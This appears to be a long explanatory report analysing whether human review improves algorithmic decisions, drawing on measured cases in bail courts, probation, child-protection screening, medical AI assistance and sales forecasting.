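The choice of weights is more contentious in courts, because one error puts the public at risk and the other can put someone in jail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of a score called the Public Safety Assessment. It uses a defendant's age and criminal history to estimate the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula turns those estimates into a recommendation. The court can release the defendant on a signed promise or demand cash bail, which the defendant must deposit before going free.

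A judge decided all 1,891 cases in the analysis, each a first arrest, and whether the judge saw the score was random. The analysis counts two kinds of error. A false positive occurs when the judge requires bail from someone who would not have been arrested again, and a false negative occurs when the judge releases someone who is then arrested again.

As with the court records discussed earlier, nobody can tell which defendants on bail would have stayed out of trouble without it. Random assignment partly solves this. Suppose each half of the trial had 1,000 defendants. In the half where the judge didn't see the score, 560 defendants were released without bail and stayed out of trouble. In the half where the judge saw it, 580 were. Because the halves differ only by chance, about the same number in each would have stayed out of trouble if released without bail, so the judge made about 20 fewer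 needless bail decisions with the score. Researchers can estimate this difference, but not the total number of needless bail decisions in either half.

Seeing the score reduced the share of cases where the judge's decision differed from the recommendation from 30% to 24%. But the changes in false positives, false negatives and total errors were all too small to distinguish from chance.

Comparing the judge with the score alone is harder, because the county never let the score decide. Some outcomes for defendants on bail were also never observed, so Ben-Michael and colleagues work out the best and worst results the score could have produced. Even with this uncertainty, following the score alone would have led to needless bail substantially more often than the judge's decisions did. The differences in false negatives were generally not significant.

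To rank the options, the researchers add up the false negatives and the false positives, multiplying the false positives by a weight for how bad they are relative to false negatives. With new crime as the outcome, the judge alone is clearly better than the score alone if a needless bail decision is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who offends. Below that, the data do not show which is better. The score alone is not clearly better at any weight from 0.01 to 100.

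The figure of 1.78 is the point at which the evidence becomes strong enough to choose between the judge and the algorithm, whereas the benefits office's 3.4 is a break-even point. The true break-even point here may be well below 1.78. Because 1.78 is above 1, the overall comparison for new crime is inconclusive at equal weights, so the paper's general statement that replacing the judge with an algorithm gives worse results depends on how harmful one considers needless bail. The evidence is stronger for non-white defendants, for whom the score alone made significantly more errors than the judge even at equal weights.

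The ranking also depends on the outcome chosen. In an earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) put the figure at 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crime. Only about 5% of defendants were arrested for a new violent crime, so if no other outcome counts, most demands for bail were needless. The judge is then preferable even if a needless bail decision is only about a third as bad as a violent crime.

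The most relevant comparison for human review is between the judge who saw the score and the score alone. In the half of the trial where the judge saw the score, the judge overrode 232 of 948 recommendations. In 162 of these cases the judge released someone for whom the score recommended bail, and in the other 70 the judge required bail when the score recommended release. The results resemble those for the judge alone, although they are inconclusive for white defendants and for men. The trial therefore provides some evidence that review reduced needless bail compared with following the score, and no evidence that the score improved on the judge.

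These are interim results from about 40% of the cases in the trial, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method. The analysis also treats every false positive as equally harmful, although a needless demand for bail does much more harm to a defendant who can't pay and stays in jail than to one who pays and goes home.

### Who should set the weights

A harm weight depends partly on facts, such as what happens to families after a wrongful denial, and partly on a judgement about how much those facts matter. *Clinical utility and cost modelling of the phi test to triage referrals*, a study of a blood test for prostate cancer, says its weight represents the decision-makers' beliefs. Those beliefs vary, and *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* notes that two patients with the same risk may reasonably have different thresholds, as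 may their doctors.

Patients bear both kinds of error in their own care, but at a benefits office the two kinds affect different people. Wrongful payments come out of the budget of the office that would set the weight, while wrongful denials harm claimants who have no say in it. Officials are also more likely to notice some errors than others. When a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, there is an arrest and perhaps a news story, but a defendant who was jailed needlessly can never prove that jail was unnecessary. Officials who choose a weight from experience will probably give more weight to the errors they hear about.

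A system's settings can weight errors before anyone discusses the weights. Earnshaw and colleagues explain that, to miss fewer cancers, DERM might label a lesion a melanoma even when it estimates only a 5% chance, and that each hospital can adjust how cautious the system is. Whoever chooses a setting that flags lesions at 5% is implicitly treating a missed melanoma as at least 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

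An office can avoid some of the argument by publishing the break-even weight and letting readers compare it with their own. It could also ask claimants, caseworkers and auditors separately how likely it must be that a claim is valid before they would pay it. If every answer were above 23%, they would all prefer the algorithm alone, even if their exact numbers differed. If claimants said 15% and auditors said 40%, they would disagree about whether to have review, and counting more errors would not settle the question.

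When opinions differ, the office can report the result over a range of weights, as the prostate study does for its thresholds. The office should fix the range before anyone sees the results, or it could choose one that makes review look good. The breast cancer study mentioned above plots thresholds up to 95%, but its interpretation was limited in advance to 5% to 30%. It explains that a single threshold would represent one preference and hide how much the result depends on the threshold chosen.

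Averaging net benefit over a range of thresholds brings the hidden weights back. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, which covers screening for opioid misuse, combines net benefit at all thresholds from 5% to 50% into one total. More than half of that range, from 25% to 50%, corresponds to weighting a missed case one to three times as heavily as a false alarm. The total therefore favours the view that a missed case is not much worse than a false alarm. The curve or a table like the office's is more informative because it shows where the best option changes.

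### Whether an introduced error counts for more

The weights so far depend on the type of error, not on whether the algorithm or the reviewer introduced it. A wrong refusal that the algorithm made and the reviewer let stand counts the same as one the reviewer introduced by overturning a correct award. Net benefit and the loss formula in the bail trial rest on the same assumption, because they score only the final decision.

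Some people would object that taking away a correct answer is worse than failing to correct a wrong one, in the way that pushing someone into a river is worse than not pulling them out. To include this view, the office can multiply every introduced error by an extra factor, k:

weighted net effect = sum of harm weight × (caught − k × introduced)

Small values of k have a large effect. If an introduced error counts 10% more than an equal error left standing, the break-even weight rises from 3.4 to 5.3, and at 20% more it rises to 8.9. Above about 1.4, the 85 introduced denials outweigh the 120 caught ones. Review then does harm on both kinds of error, and no weight on wrongful denials could justify it. For this office, the choice of k could matter more than the choice of w. (The cost ratio in the formula for the best criterion also compares introduced with missed errors, so the same question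 affects how strict reviewers should be.)

The best argument against giving introduced errors a higher weight than missed ones is that claimants can't tell the difference, since they receive the same letter and go without the same money. The office also bears some responsibility for a missed error, because a member of staff looked at the refusal and approved it. The extra weight seems to measure how much the office is to blame, not how much harm the claimant suffers. An office may care about blame, but it should then also report the result with k = 1, so that readers can see how much of the conclusion depends on the extra weight.

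Ben-Michael and colleagues point out a different problem with treating errors of one kind as equal. They judge a bail decision only by what the defendant would have done if released without bail. Some defendants might commit a new crime whether or not the judge demands bail. Demanding bail from them counts as the right decision although it prevents nothing, and a reviewer who changes a release to bail gets credit for correcting an error even though the change helps nobody. Separating these defendants from those whom bail would have stopped requires stronger assumptions than the trial can support.

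### Gains and losses that fall on different people

Any net figure offsets some people's losses with other people's gains. At the benefits office, reviewers' interventions lead to 120 people receiving money they are entitled to and 85 others losing money they are entitled to. The net figure is 35, but the gains of the 120 do not help the 85.

One defence is that no claimant knows before applying which group they will be in. A claimant who knows nothing else about their chances has a 2% risk of wrongful denial without review and 1.65% with it, so all such claimants have a reason to prefer review, at least if they set aside wrongful payments.

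This defence works only if the risks are spread evenly. Suppose 2,000 of the claimants speak little English, and reviewers catch 20 wrongful denials among them but introduce 50, perhaps because they misread hesitant answers on the phone. Among everyone else they catch 100 and introduce 35. Wrongful denials still fall by 35 overall, but they rise by 30 among claimants with little English, who could have predicted that they would be worse off. The office would discover this only by calculating the change for each group separately, as Ben-Michael and colleagues did by race and sex.

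A stricter view is that no number of gains can make up for wrongly refusing someone who would otherwise have received the money. This view does not by itself favour using the algorithm alone, because abolishing review would harm the 120 people whose wrongful denials the reviewers now catch. It favours the algorithm alone only if one also believes that introducing an error is worse than leaving an equal one in place.

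## Measured cases in courts, probation and child protection

Unlike eligibility for benefits, which an adjudicator can work out, the right answer in courts, probation and child protection depends on what someone would do later, and the decision can change or hide that behavior. Three large American studies have tried to measure human review in these three settings. Two found that overrides made predictions worse on average, and one found that staff often resisted an algorithm's mistakes.

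### Bail judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges who decided 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report that scored the risk of a new arrest and the risk of a missed court date, each from 1 to 6. The algorithm recommended detention for everyone with the highest new-arrest score, about 16% of defendants. By law, the judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended. They overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases, releasing 54% of the defendants it would have detained and detaining 12% of those it would have released.

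As in other court records, researchers see misconduct only among defendants whom judges released, so they can't check whether a decision to detain was better than the algorithm's recommendation. The conclusion therefore depends on how detained defendants would have behaved if released. If none would have committed misconduct, 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and if all would have, none of the judges did.

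To fill the gap, Angelova and colleagues used the court's rota. The court runs day and night, and the judge on duty takes whichever cases come in. Judges who work the same shifts in the same period therefore see much the same mix of defendants, almost as if cases were assigned at random. Some of these judges release nearly everyone with a low score, so the misconduct rate among the people they release is close to the rate the whole low-score group would have if everyone in it were released.

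Few judges release everyone, so the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. They estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have committed misconduct if released, compared with 13.8% of those the algorithm recommended for release. They repeated the exercise for other scores to estimate the misconduct rate that the algorithm would have produced at any release rate.

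The judges studied by Angelova and colleagues differed in strictness, with some releasing little more than 70% of defendants and others more than 95%. The defendants a strict judge released could have a lower misconduct rate than those a lenient judge released, even if the strict judge was no better at telling who was risky. The researchers therefore compared each judge with a version of the algorithm that released the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest risk scores. A judge who overrides the algorithm only to release more or fewer people will match this version. If she ranks defendants differently, the misconduct rate among those she releases will be lower when her ranking is better than the algorithm's and higher when it is worse. In signal detection terms, the comparison removes differences in criterion and leaves differences in sensitivity.

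Fixing the release rate also means that any difference in one kind of error is matched by an equal difference in the other. If a judge and the algorithm each release 83 of 100 defendants, and the judge's 83 include two more people who commit misconduct, the judge must also have detained two more people who would not have committed any.

Judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with following the algorithm at the same release rates. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen whom to release at random. Angelova and colleagues published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, with the same 90% finding.

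### A rough count of the judges' errors

The study does not count the errors that judges corrected and introduced, but its figures allow an estimate if judges' decisions are compared with the algorithm's actual recommendations. Judges released 3,142 defendants whom the algorithm would have detained, and 29% of them committed misconduct, so these overrides corrected about 2,230 errors and introduced about 910.

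The judges also detained 3,784 of the 31,992 defendants whom the algorithm would have released. If 13.8% of the 31,992 would have committed misconduct, that is about 4,410 people. About 3,950 of them were among those the judges released, which leaves about 460 among the 3,784 detained.

| Override | Number | Caught errors | Introduced errors | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released, against a recommendation to detain | 3,142 | 2,230 | 910 | +1,320 |
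| Detained, against a recommendation to release | 3,784 | 460 | 3,320 | −2,860 |
| All overrides | 6,926 | 2,690 | 4,230 | −1,540 |

On these figures, override precision was about 39%, and review added about four errors per 100 cases. The 460 is the least certain number, because the estimate behind it has a margin of error of about 500 people either way. But even if the true number were 1,000, judges would have introduced more errors than they corrected.

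The table treats a needless detention and a case of misconduct as equally bad, though few people would. On the central estimate, overrides did more harm than good under any weighting, because they increased both kinds of error. They prevented misconduct by 460 people but allowed it by 910, and they spared 2,230 people a needless detention but imposed one on 3,320. The weighting would matter if the 460 were really 1,000, because overrides would then, on balance, have prevented misconduct by about 90 people and added about 550 needless detentions.

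Angelova and colleagues' finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is much better supported than their finding that most did no better than chance. The share who did worse than the algorithm stayed between 74% and 98% when the researchers changed the definition of misconduct, extended the line differently, or looked separately at defendants of different races, ages and education levels. The estimate that 69% did no better than chance has a standard error of 14 percentage points. It rises to 92% with another way of extending the line, and falls to 41% without the adjustment for differences between shifts and to 20% if only missed court dates count.

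### What the better judges did differently

The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show reliably who beat the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues therefore classed judges as "high-skill" if their estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%. This threshold is generous, since a judge who was 80% likely to be worse would qualify. Still, the differences between judges were not just luck, because judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise.

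The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar scores and records. They were also similar in experience, sex, race, party and legal training. The only characteristic that distinguished them was previous police work, with former officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

The researchers then tested whether information the algorithm did not use mattered. For each group of judges, they trained a model to predict the group's release decisions from the algorithm's own inputs. The two models would have produced nearly identical misconduct rates, but the better judges did better than their model and the others did worse than theirs. Whatever else the judges were responding to therefore helped the first group and misled the second. In a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, published in *Man and Machine*, Dyevre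 and Shahvaroughi (2026) make the same distinction between case-specific facts that an algorithm does not record, such as signs of remorse, and noise, such as the judge's fatigue.

Some of the noise has identifiable sources. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people with an out-of-state address, and probably people with no telephone, though neither fact is a good predictor of misconduct. They gave too little weight to the warnings that court staff had added to the report, which do predict misconduct. They also seem to have reacted to unrelated cases. After another defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate did not change. The difference between the groups falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. In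 a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, and less to demographic facts, chiefly race.

The better judges may also have done well partly because the treatment and supervision they ordered prevented misconduct, not only because they better judged who was dangerous. They were 9 percentage points more likely to order drug or alcohol treatment and 13 points more likely to order supervision, while the weaker judges more often demanded cash. Cash bail can itself cause errors, because the report doesn't show what a defendant can afford. A judge may set an amount she expects the defendant to pay, and the study counts a detention if he can't.

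### Probation officers

People on probation stay in the community whatever their risk level, so researchers can see whether each of them is arrested again. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) used this to study 259,571 people under US federal supervision. Officers score each person on 15 items in the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, and the total puts the person in one of four risk levels, from low to high. An officer who disagrees can choose another level with a supervisor's approval.

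Officers changed the level of 27,480 people, or 10.6%, and about 99% of the changes were upward. Slightly more than half were policy overrides, which the rules allow for certain categories of people. Most of these concerned people convicted of sex offences, and officers moved 93% of that group to the highest level whatever their score. The other changes were discretionary overrides, which officers had to justify in writing.

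To test whether the changes improved prediction, Cohen and colleagues used the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen person who was later rearrested had a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person who was not, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that everyone who was rearrested ranked above everyone who was not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of pretrial tools that found values from 0.64 to 0.73, so these tools rank people only moderately well to begin with.

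| Type of override | People | AUC before override | AUC after override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, sex offence | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Policy, other | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All overrides | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The largest fall in AUC is partly arithmetic. If officers give nearly everyone the same level, most pairs are ties and the AUC has to approach 0.5. The policy discarded the score's ranking of these people without replacing it. The fall also reveals little about individual judgement, since officers were applying a rule about a category. The loss was smaller for discretionary overrides, which are closer to what people usually mean by human review.

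The federal result is not unusual. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covers 21 studies of eight risk tools for adults and young people. In the studies that analysed overridden cases separately, the combined AUC was 0.674 (95% CI 0.638 to 0.711) before the override and 0.593 (95% CI 0.540 to 0.646) after it. The federal study fits the review's criteria, so the two may not be independent evidence.

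Predictive accuracy can also fall when most overrides lower the risk level. Cohen and colleagues describe a Canadian study in which 144 of 237 overrides did so, and the AUC fell. In an Ohio study of young offenders, however, the fall was too small to distinguish from chance.

### What a lower AUC says about errors

An AUC depends only on the order in which people are ranked, so it doesn't count errors. If a service added a fifth supervision level and moved everyone up by one, the AUC would stay the same although everyone would be supervised more closely. A person with, say, a 15% chance of rearrest also has no correct level until someone decides how much supervision that risk justifies.

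The bail study's method can bring us closer to a count. After the overrides, 17,001 of the 27,480 people were at the highest level, and police rearrested about 2,870 of them within two years. If officers had filled those 17,001 places by original risk level, starting from the top, the rearrest rates observed for each level imply that the group would have included about 3,390 people who were rearrested, or 520 more. For discretionary overrides alone, officers placed 4,153 people at the highest level, about 900 of whom were rearrested. If officers had filled those places by the score's ranking, the group would have included about 1,020 people who were rearrested. By this measure, officers closely supervised several hundred people who turned out not to need it and left out as many who did.

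That conclusion assumes that supervision has no effect on rearrest. If an officer correctly sees that someone scored as low risk is dangerous, moves him to the highest level and thereby prevents him from reoffending, the override will be recorded as a false alarm. The better the supervision worked, the worse good overrides would look. Closer supervision might also increase rearrests, because an officer who checks on someone more often may discover more offences. The overrides would then look better than they were.

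Cohen and colleagues warn against crediting effective supervision for the low rearrest rates in the upper levels, noting that the overall rate for overridden people was 15.0% whether they are sorted by original or adjusted level. But both totals count the same people and the same arrests, so they could not have differed. The comparison doesn't show what would have happened without the extra supervision.

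They also matched overridden people with others who had similar scores and backgrounds. At the same final level of supervision, the overridden people had about 60% lower odds of rearrest. Either explanation would produce this result, since someone an officer moved up to a level usually has a lower score than someone who reached it on points.

An earlier federal study comes closer to a fair test. It found that people whose scores officers had overridden were rearrested about as often as others at their original level. The simplest reading is that the score was right about them, but the rates would also match if officers had picked out people with twice the usual risk for their level and supervision had halved that risk. To tell which is true, a service would have to keep a random selection of the people whom officers wanted to move up at their original level, and compare their results with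 those of the people who were moved.

Rearrest may also be a poor measure of what officers were trying to prevent, because it covers any new felony or misdemeanour, while the policy on sex offences was meant to protect the public from one kind of crime. A Canadian study of young offenders did find that overrides weakened the prediction of sexual reoffending as well, but it covered only 388 people. In other federal overrides, some officers raised a person's level because a court condition, such as electronic location monitoring, made the case more work, not because they predicted reoffending.

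Despite their results, Cohen and colleagues would keep overrides but use them sparingly. They expect that, without overrides, officers would still supervise some low-risk people more closely, or adjust the answers to get the score they wanted. Overrides are at least recorded, so they can be counted.

### A child-protection hotline with a faulty score

Allegheny County's screening tool, described at the start, let researchers see what staff do when scores are wrong. The hotline worker sees a score from 1 to 20 and can "screen in" the family, which means sending the case for investigation. If the tool predicts a high enough risk that a child will be removed from home, it marks the case as a mandatory screen-in, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to turn it away. The tool went into use in August 2016, and the county later discovered that a fault had been feeding it wrong data. Some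 database queries returned zero when they should have returned other information, such as a past contact with the authorities.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores with the correct data and compared them with those staff had seen. They excluded calls the county was legally required to investigate and families already under investigation, because staff had no choice in those cases. This left 11,802 referrals.

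Staff screened in 66% of all cases that the tool marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those that it should not have marked that way. They corrected more clearly for scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in nearly 60% of the families whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. Families who should have been mandatory screen-ins were about equally likely to be investigated however low their displayed score was. When the displayed score was too high, staff noticeably corrected for it only at the very top of the scale.

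Investigations supported the staff's choices. Among screened-in families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

Workers may have spotted something wrong with particular scores, but the results would look largely the same if they had given the score little weight and decided from the call and the family's file, without noticing any fault. Staff did not ignore the tool altogether, because their decisions followed the scores more closely after its introduction than before. The study shows that their decisions were less wrong than the displayed scores, but it does not show that they could tell a faulty score from a sound one.

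It also does not measure how often staff wrongly overturned correct scores. The 66% means that staff turned away about a third of the families marked as mandatory, most of whom may have had a correct mark. Suppose that all the families with correct marks needed investigating and none of those with faulty marks did. Staff would then have a catch rate of 43% and a false-override rate somewhat below 34%. By the break-even formula, their overrides would reduce errors only if at least roughly 40% of the marks were faulty, but most displayed scores were equal or close to the true ones.

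That supposition is too hard on the staff. De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that call workers must consider more than risk, including what the caller said, whether anyone has investigated the family recently, and how many investigations the county can carry out. Staff may have been right to turn away many of the families whose scores were correct. Nobody can check this from these data, because no social worker visited those families. Bail data have a similar gap, because nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released.

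### Why the results differ

Some reviewers had better information than others. Hotline staff heard the call and could look up the family's correct records, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The bail judges usually decided from the written report before the hearing, which took place by video, generally lasted under five minutes and seldom included a question to the defendant. Apart from the score's inputs, they had little more than a description of the charge, an address and some remarks by court staff. Probation officers could investigate a person's life more thoroughly, but more than half of the reasons they gave for discretionary overrides, such as drug problems or a criminal record, were factors the score already counted. Overriding for these reasons gives the same facts extra weight instead of adding information the score lacks.

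The algorithms were also wrong in different ways. At the hotline, the wrong scores came from wrong inputs, and a worker with the file open could see that a family with a long history had a strangely low score. The bail algorithm had no known fault of this kind. About 14% of the defendants it would release commit misconduct, and there may be nothing in their records or manner to distinguish them from the rest. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that people can easily see when a computer has mistaken a dog for a cat but are much less reliable at judging who will appear in court. The hotline result is therefore good evidence that experienced staff can protect an agency from corrupted data, but weaker evidence that they would improve on the same tool once the county had repaired it.

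The studies also defined a correct decision differently. De-Arteaga and colleagues mainly compared staff with a corrected version of the same algorithm, and by that standard any override of a correctly calculated score is an error. Under the same standard, Angelova and colleagues would have counted all 3,142 releases against the algorithm's advice as errors, including the roughly 2,230 that led to no misconduct. The choice of comparison also matters within a single field. In the Dane County bail trial, the judge made fewer needless demands for bail than the score alone would have. This does not contradict the finding that most of the 62 judges ranked defendants worse than their algorithm did, because the trial involved only one judge and did not hold the release rate fixed.

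Angelova and colleagues suggest using their method wherever cases are assigned at random and the purpose of the decision is known and measurable. A hotline that passed each call to the next free worker would meet the first condition. Researchers could then look at workers who screened in nearly every family with a given score to see how many of those families needed help. The second condition would be harder to meet because a county would first have to agree on what screening is meant to achieve.

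## Measured cases in medicine, forecasting and controlled experiments

Researchers who study diagnosis or sales forecasting can often find out the right answer for every case, whatever the reviewer decided. A biopsy shows whether a patient had a tumour even if the doctor saw nothing, and next month's sales show how accurate a forecast was. This makes introduced errors easier to count than in a bail court. Many studies still do not report them, because they compare people who had an algorithm's help with people who did not, without reporting how the algorithm would have done alone.

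### Endoscopists looking for early tumours

Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer, and early tumours in it are hard to see. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) analysed a trial in which 22 endoscopists, four of them experts, judged videos of the condition with and without an AI system that marks suspicious areas on the screen. Pathologists had confirmed the diagnosis for each of the 96 videos, so the correct answers did not depend on anyone's reading of the videos.

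The researchers sorted 1,034 decisions by whether the AI was right, and whether the endoscopist was right without it and with it. The AI was right in 880 (85.1%). Endoscopists were right in 710 (68.7%) without the AI and 770 (74.5%) with it. In 165 decisions (16%, the figure the researchers highlight), the endoscopist saw a correct AI suggestion and was still wrong. In another 55, the AI was wrong but the endoscopist was right after seeing its suggestion. Those 55 are about 5% of all decisions, but 36% of the 154 that the AI got wrong.

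The endoscopists were more accurate with the AI than without it, but less accurate than the AI alone. With its help, they corrected 91 of their own mistakes and changed 31 right answers to wrong ones, a net gain of 60 correct answers. They also corrected 55 of the AI's errors but introduced 165 new ones, a net loss of 110 correct answers relative to the AI alone, or 10.6 per 100 decisions.

The endoscopist had the right answer and abandoned it in only 11 of the 165 introduced errors. In the other 154, the endoscopist was wrong both with and without the AI. When the researchers asked why they had disregarded the AI, examiners often could give no reason except that its suggestion "did not feel right".

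Roser and colleagues estimate that examiners who trusted the AI blindly would have judged about 16% more cases correctly. This estimate exaggerates the case against review because it counts only the errors that review introduced. Blind trust would have gained 165 correct answers but lost 55, a net gain of 10.6 percentage points.

The researchers also suggest that experts were more reluctant to trust the AI. Experts were significantly more likely than the others to drop a right answer that the AI supported, but this finding is based on the same 11 cases, five of them from experts. Across all the AI's outputs, the two groups hardly differed. Both overturned 19% of its correct outputs, while experts caught 33% of its errors and the others caught 37%.

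The published counts do not separate missed tumours from false alarms. If all 55 errors that review caught were tumours the AI had missed, and all 165 it introduced were false alarms, review would be worthwhile for anyone who thinks a missed tumour is more than three times as bad as a false alarm. If the 55 were false alarms and the 165 were missed tumours, review would be much worse than the totals suggest.

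### Clinicians looking at eardrums

Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, had 13 clinicians diagnose 100 pictures of eardrums. Each picture showed chronic middle ear disease, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. Three months later the same clinicians diagnosed the pictures again, this time with an AI system's answers to look at. The AI diagnosed 95 of the 100 pictures correctly, so if the clinicians had always accepted its answer, they would have given 1,235 right answers out of 1,300. They gave 833 right answers without the AI and 1,171 with it.

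Their first answer differed from the AI's in 499 of the 1,300 assessments. They accepted the AI's answer in 395 of these and were right 96% of the time. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in 33 (32%). Junior residents were right in only 8 of their 48 rejections. Senior residents (14 of 30) and professors (11 of 26) did better, but every group was wrong in more than half of its rejections.

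Those disagreements do not include all the introduced errors. In 33 other assessments, a clinician first gave the same correct answer as the AI, then gave a wrong one three months later with the AI's correct answer on the screen. Yi and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary inconsistency of people reading the same picture twice. The errors would be just as bad for a patient whatever their cause, and these 33 make up about a third of all the errors the clinicians introduced. The table gives ranges for the totals because they cannot be calculated exactly from the published figures.

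| | Roser and colleagues | Yi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,034 | 1,300 |
| AI alone right | 85.1% | 95.0% |
| Clinicians right without AI | 68.7% | 64.1% |
| Clinicians right with AI | 74.5% | 90.1% |
| Caught errors | 55 | 33 to 38 |
| Introduced errors | 165 | 97 to 102 |
| Net effect | −110 | −64 |
| Catch rate | 36% | 51% to 58% |
| False-override rate | 19% | 8% |
| Break-even AI error rate | 34% | 12% to 13% |

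In both studies, reviewers with these rates would have reduced the number of errors only if the AI had been wrong more than twice as often as it was.

The ear study probably overstates the AI's accuracy somewhat. Two otologists labelled every picture, and the researchers used only the pictures on which the two agreed to train and test the AI. The AI therefore learned from the same people whose agreement defined the right answer, while a clinician who diagnosed slightly differently would be marked wrong. The excluded pictures may also have been the ones where a second opinion would have helped most. On one secondary question, whether part of the eardrum had been drawn inwards, senior residents with the AI got 99% right and the AI alone got 98%, a difference of five errors in 500 assessments, which is too small to rule out chance.

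### Corrections written by a model

In Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, no clinician corrected anything, much as no people took part in the earlier experiment with language models as overseers. The researchers replayed 300 medical cases step by step. At each step an AI system saw only the evidence available by then and decided on tests, treatment and diagnosis. A language model acting as judge picked out the first serious error in a run. From that point the same system carried on for two more steps under different kinds of feedback. It got no feedback, a bare instruction to reconsider a rejected decision, or a correction, drafted by a model, that stated the problem, the right action and the reasons. (A further version gave the same correction as plain prose and worked about as well.)

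Across 236 errors in the Chinese hospital's cases, the judge flagged a new potentially unsafe element after 45.1% of structured corrections and 28.3% of bare rejections. The judge was stricter than clinically trained raters. It labelled about half of all decisions potentially unsafe, while the raters labelled 23.5% that way. When those raters assessed 150 errors from all three of the study's sources, they found new potentially unsafe problems after 30.2% of structured corrections, 19.7% of bare rejections and 16.0% of cases with no feedback.

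Compared with the version with no feedback, which is the algorithm-alone baseline, the structured correction removed about 50 more of every 100 original errors (73.6% against 24.0%) and led to about 14 more cases with a new unsafe problem. This is worthwhile unless a new problem is more than about 3.5 times as bad as an error left in place. A bare rejection removed 24.8% of the errors, hardly more than no feedback. An organisation whose reviewers can only send work back to the same system would be badly mistaken to count each rejection as a caught error.

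However, the raters confirmed that the original decision was an error in only 84 of the 150 cases. In the other 66, the correction may have changed an acceptable decision, and the study could still count the change as an error removed. Among the 84 confirmed errors, structured corrections still did better than bare rejections, removing 54 more errors per 100 but leading to 11 more new problems. The raters' agreement about harm was also low.

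Few of the new problems seem to come from bad corrections, since the raters thought only 9% of the corrections introduced a risk of their own. Chen, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the AI systems kept following a correction after new test results had made it out of date. Claims unsupported by the current evidence made up 21% of the new unsafe problems after a structured correction and 13% after a bare rejection, which fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. A clinician who stayed with the case could revise the advice at the next step, so these rates may not apply to corrections by people.

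### Managers who adjust sales forecasts

Companies that sell goods commonly forecast demand with a statistical program and let a manager adjust the result. They can later use sales figures to measure each forecast's error, including the error of forecasts that nobody adjusted. "Forecast value added" is the error of the statistical forecast minus the error of the adjusted one.

If the program forecasts sales of 1,000 units, the manager raises this to 1,200 because of a promotion, and the company sells 1,080, the error grows from 80 to 120. The value added is −40, although the manager was right to expect more sales. An adjustment in the right direction reduces the error only if it is less than twice the size of the change needed, so in this case any increase of less than 160 units would have helped.

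Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. In three of the four, managers' adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which they interpreted as a bias towards optimism.

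The most likely reason that size mattered is that managers make large changes when they know something specific, such as a lost customer or a planned promotion, and small ones when the forecast just looks a little off. The large changes would then resemble Meehl's broken leg, and the small ones would resemble the judge's impression of a sullen defendant.

Counting the harmful adjustments to numerical forecasts can mislead, because adjustments change the error by different amounts. If 70 small adjustments each add 2 units of error and 30 large ones each remove 20, most adjustments do harm, but the 100 adjustments together remove 460 units of error.

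Forecasts can also affect the sales used to judge them. If a manager lowers a forecast and the shop orders less stock, it cannot sell more than it ordered, so the lower forecast may look accurate even if customers wanted more. Where companies record sales rather than customer orders, this could make downward adjustments look better than they are.

### Students who left the worst advice alone

In Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova describe a forecasting experiment they ran in 2021. They asked 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, to predict from short personal profiles how well other people had done in a maths test. The students could use an estimate from a statistical model or one from other people. The researchers chose two almost identical estimates for each profile and told the students that both kinds were wrong by 15 to 20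 percentiles on average.

Students who were allowed to adjust the estimates made the final predictions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small errors, and tended to change them less when they did. This held whether the estimate came from the model or from people. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the monitors failed as a safeguard against large errors.

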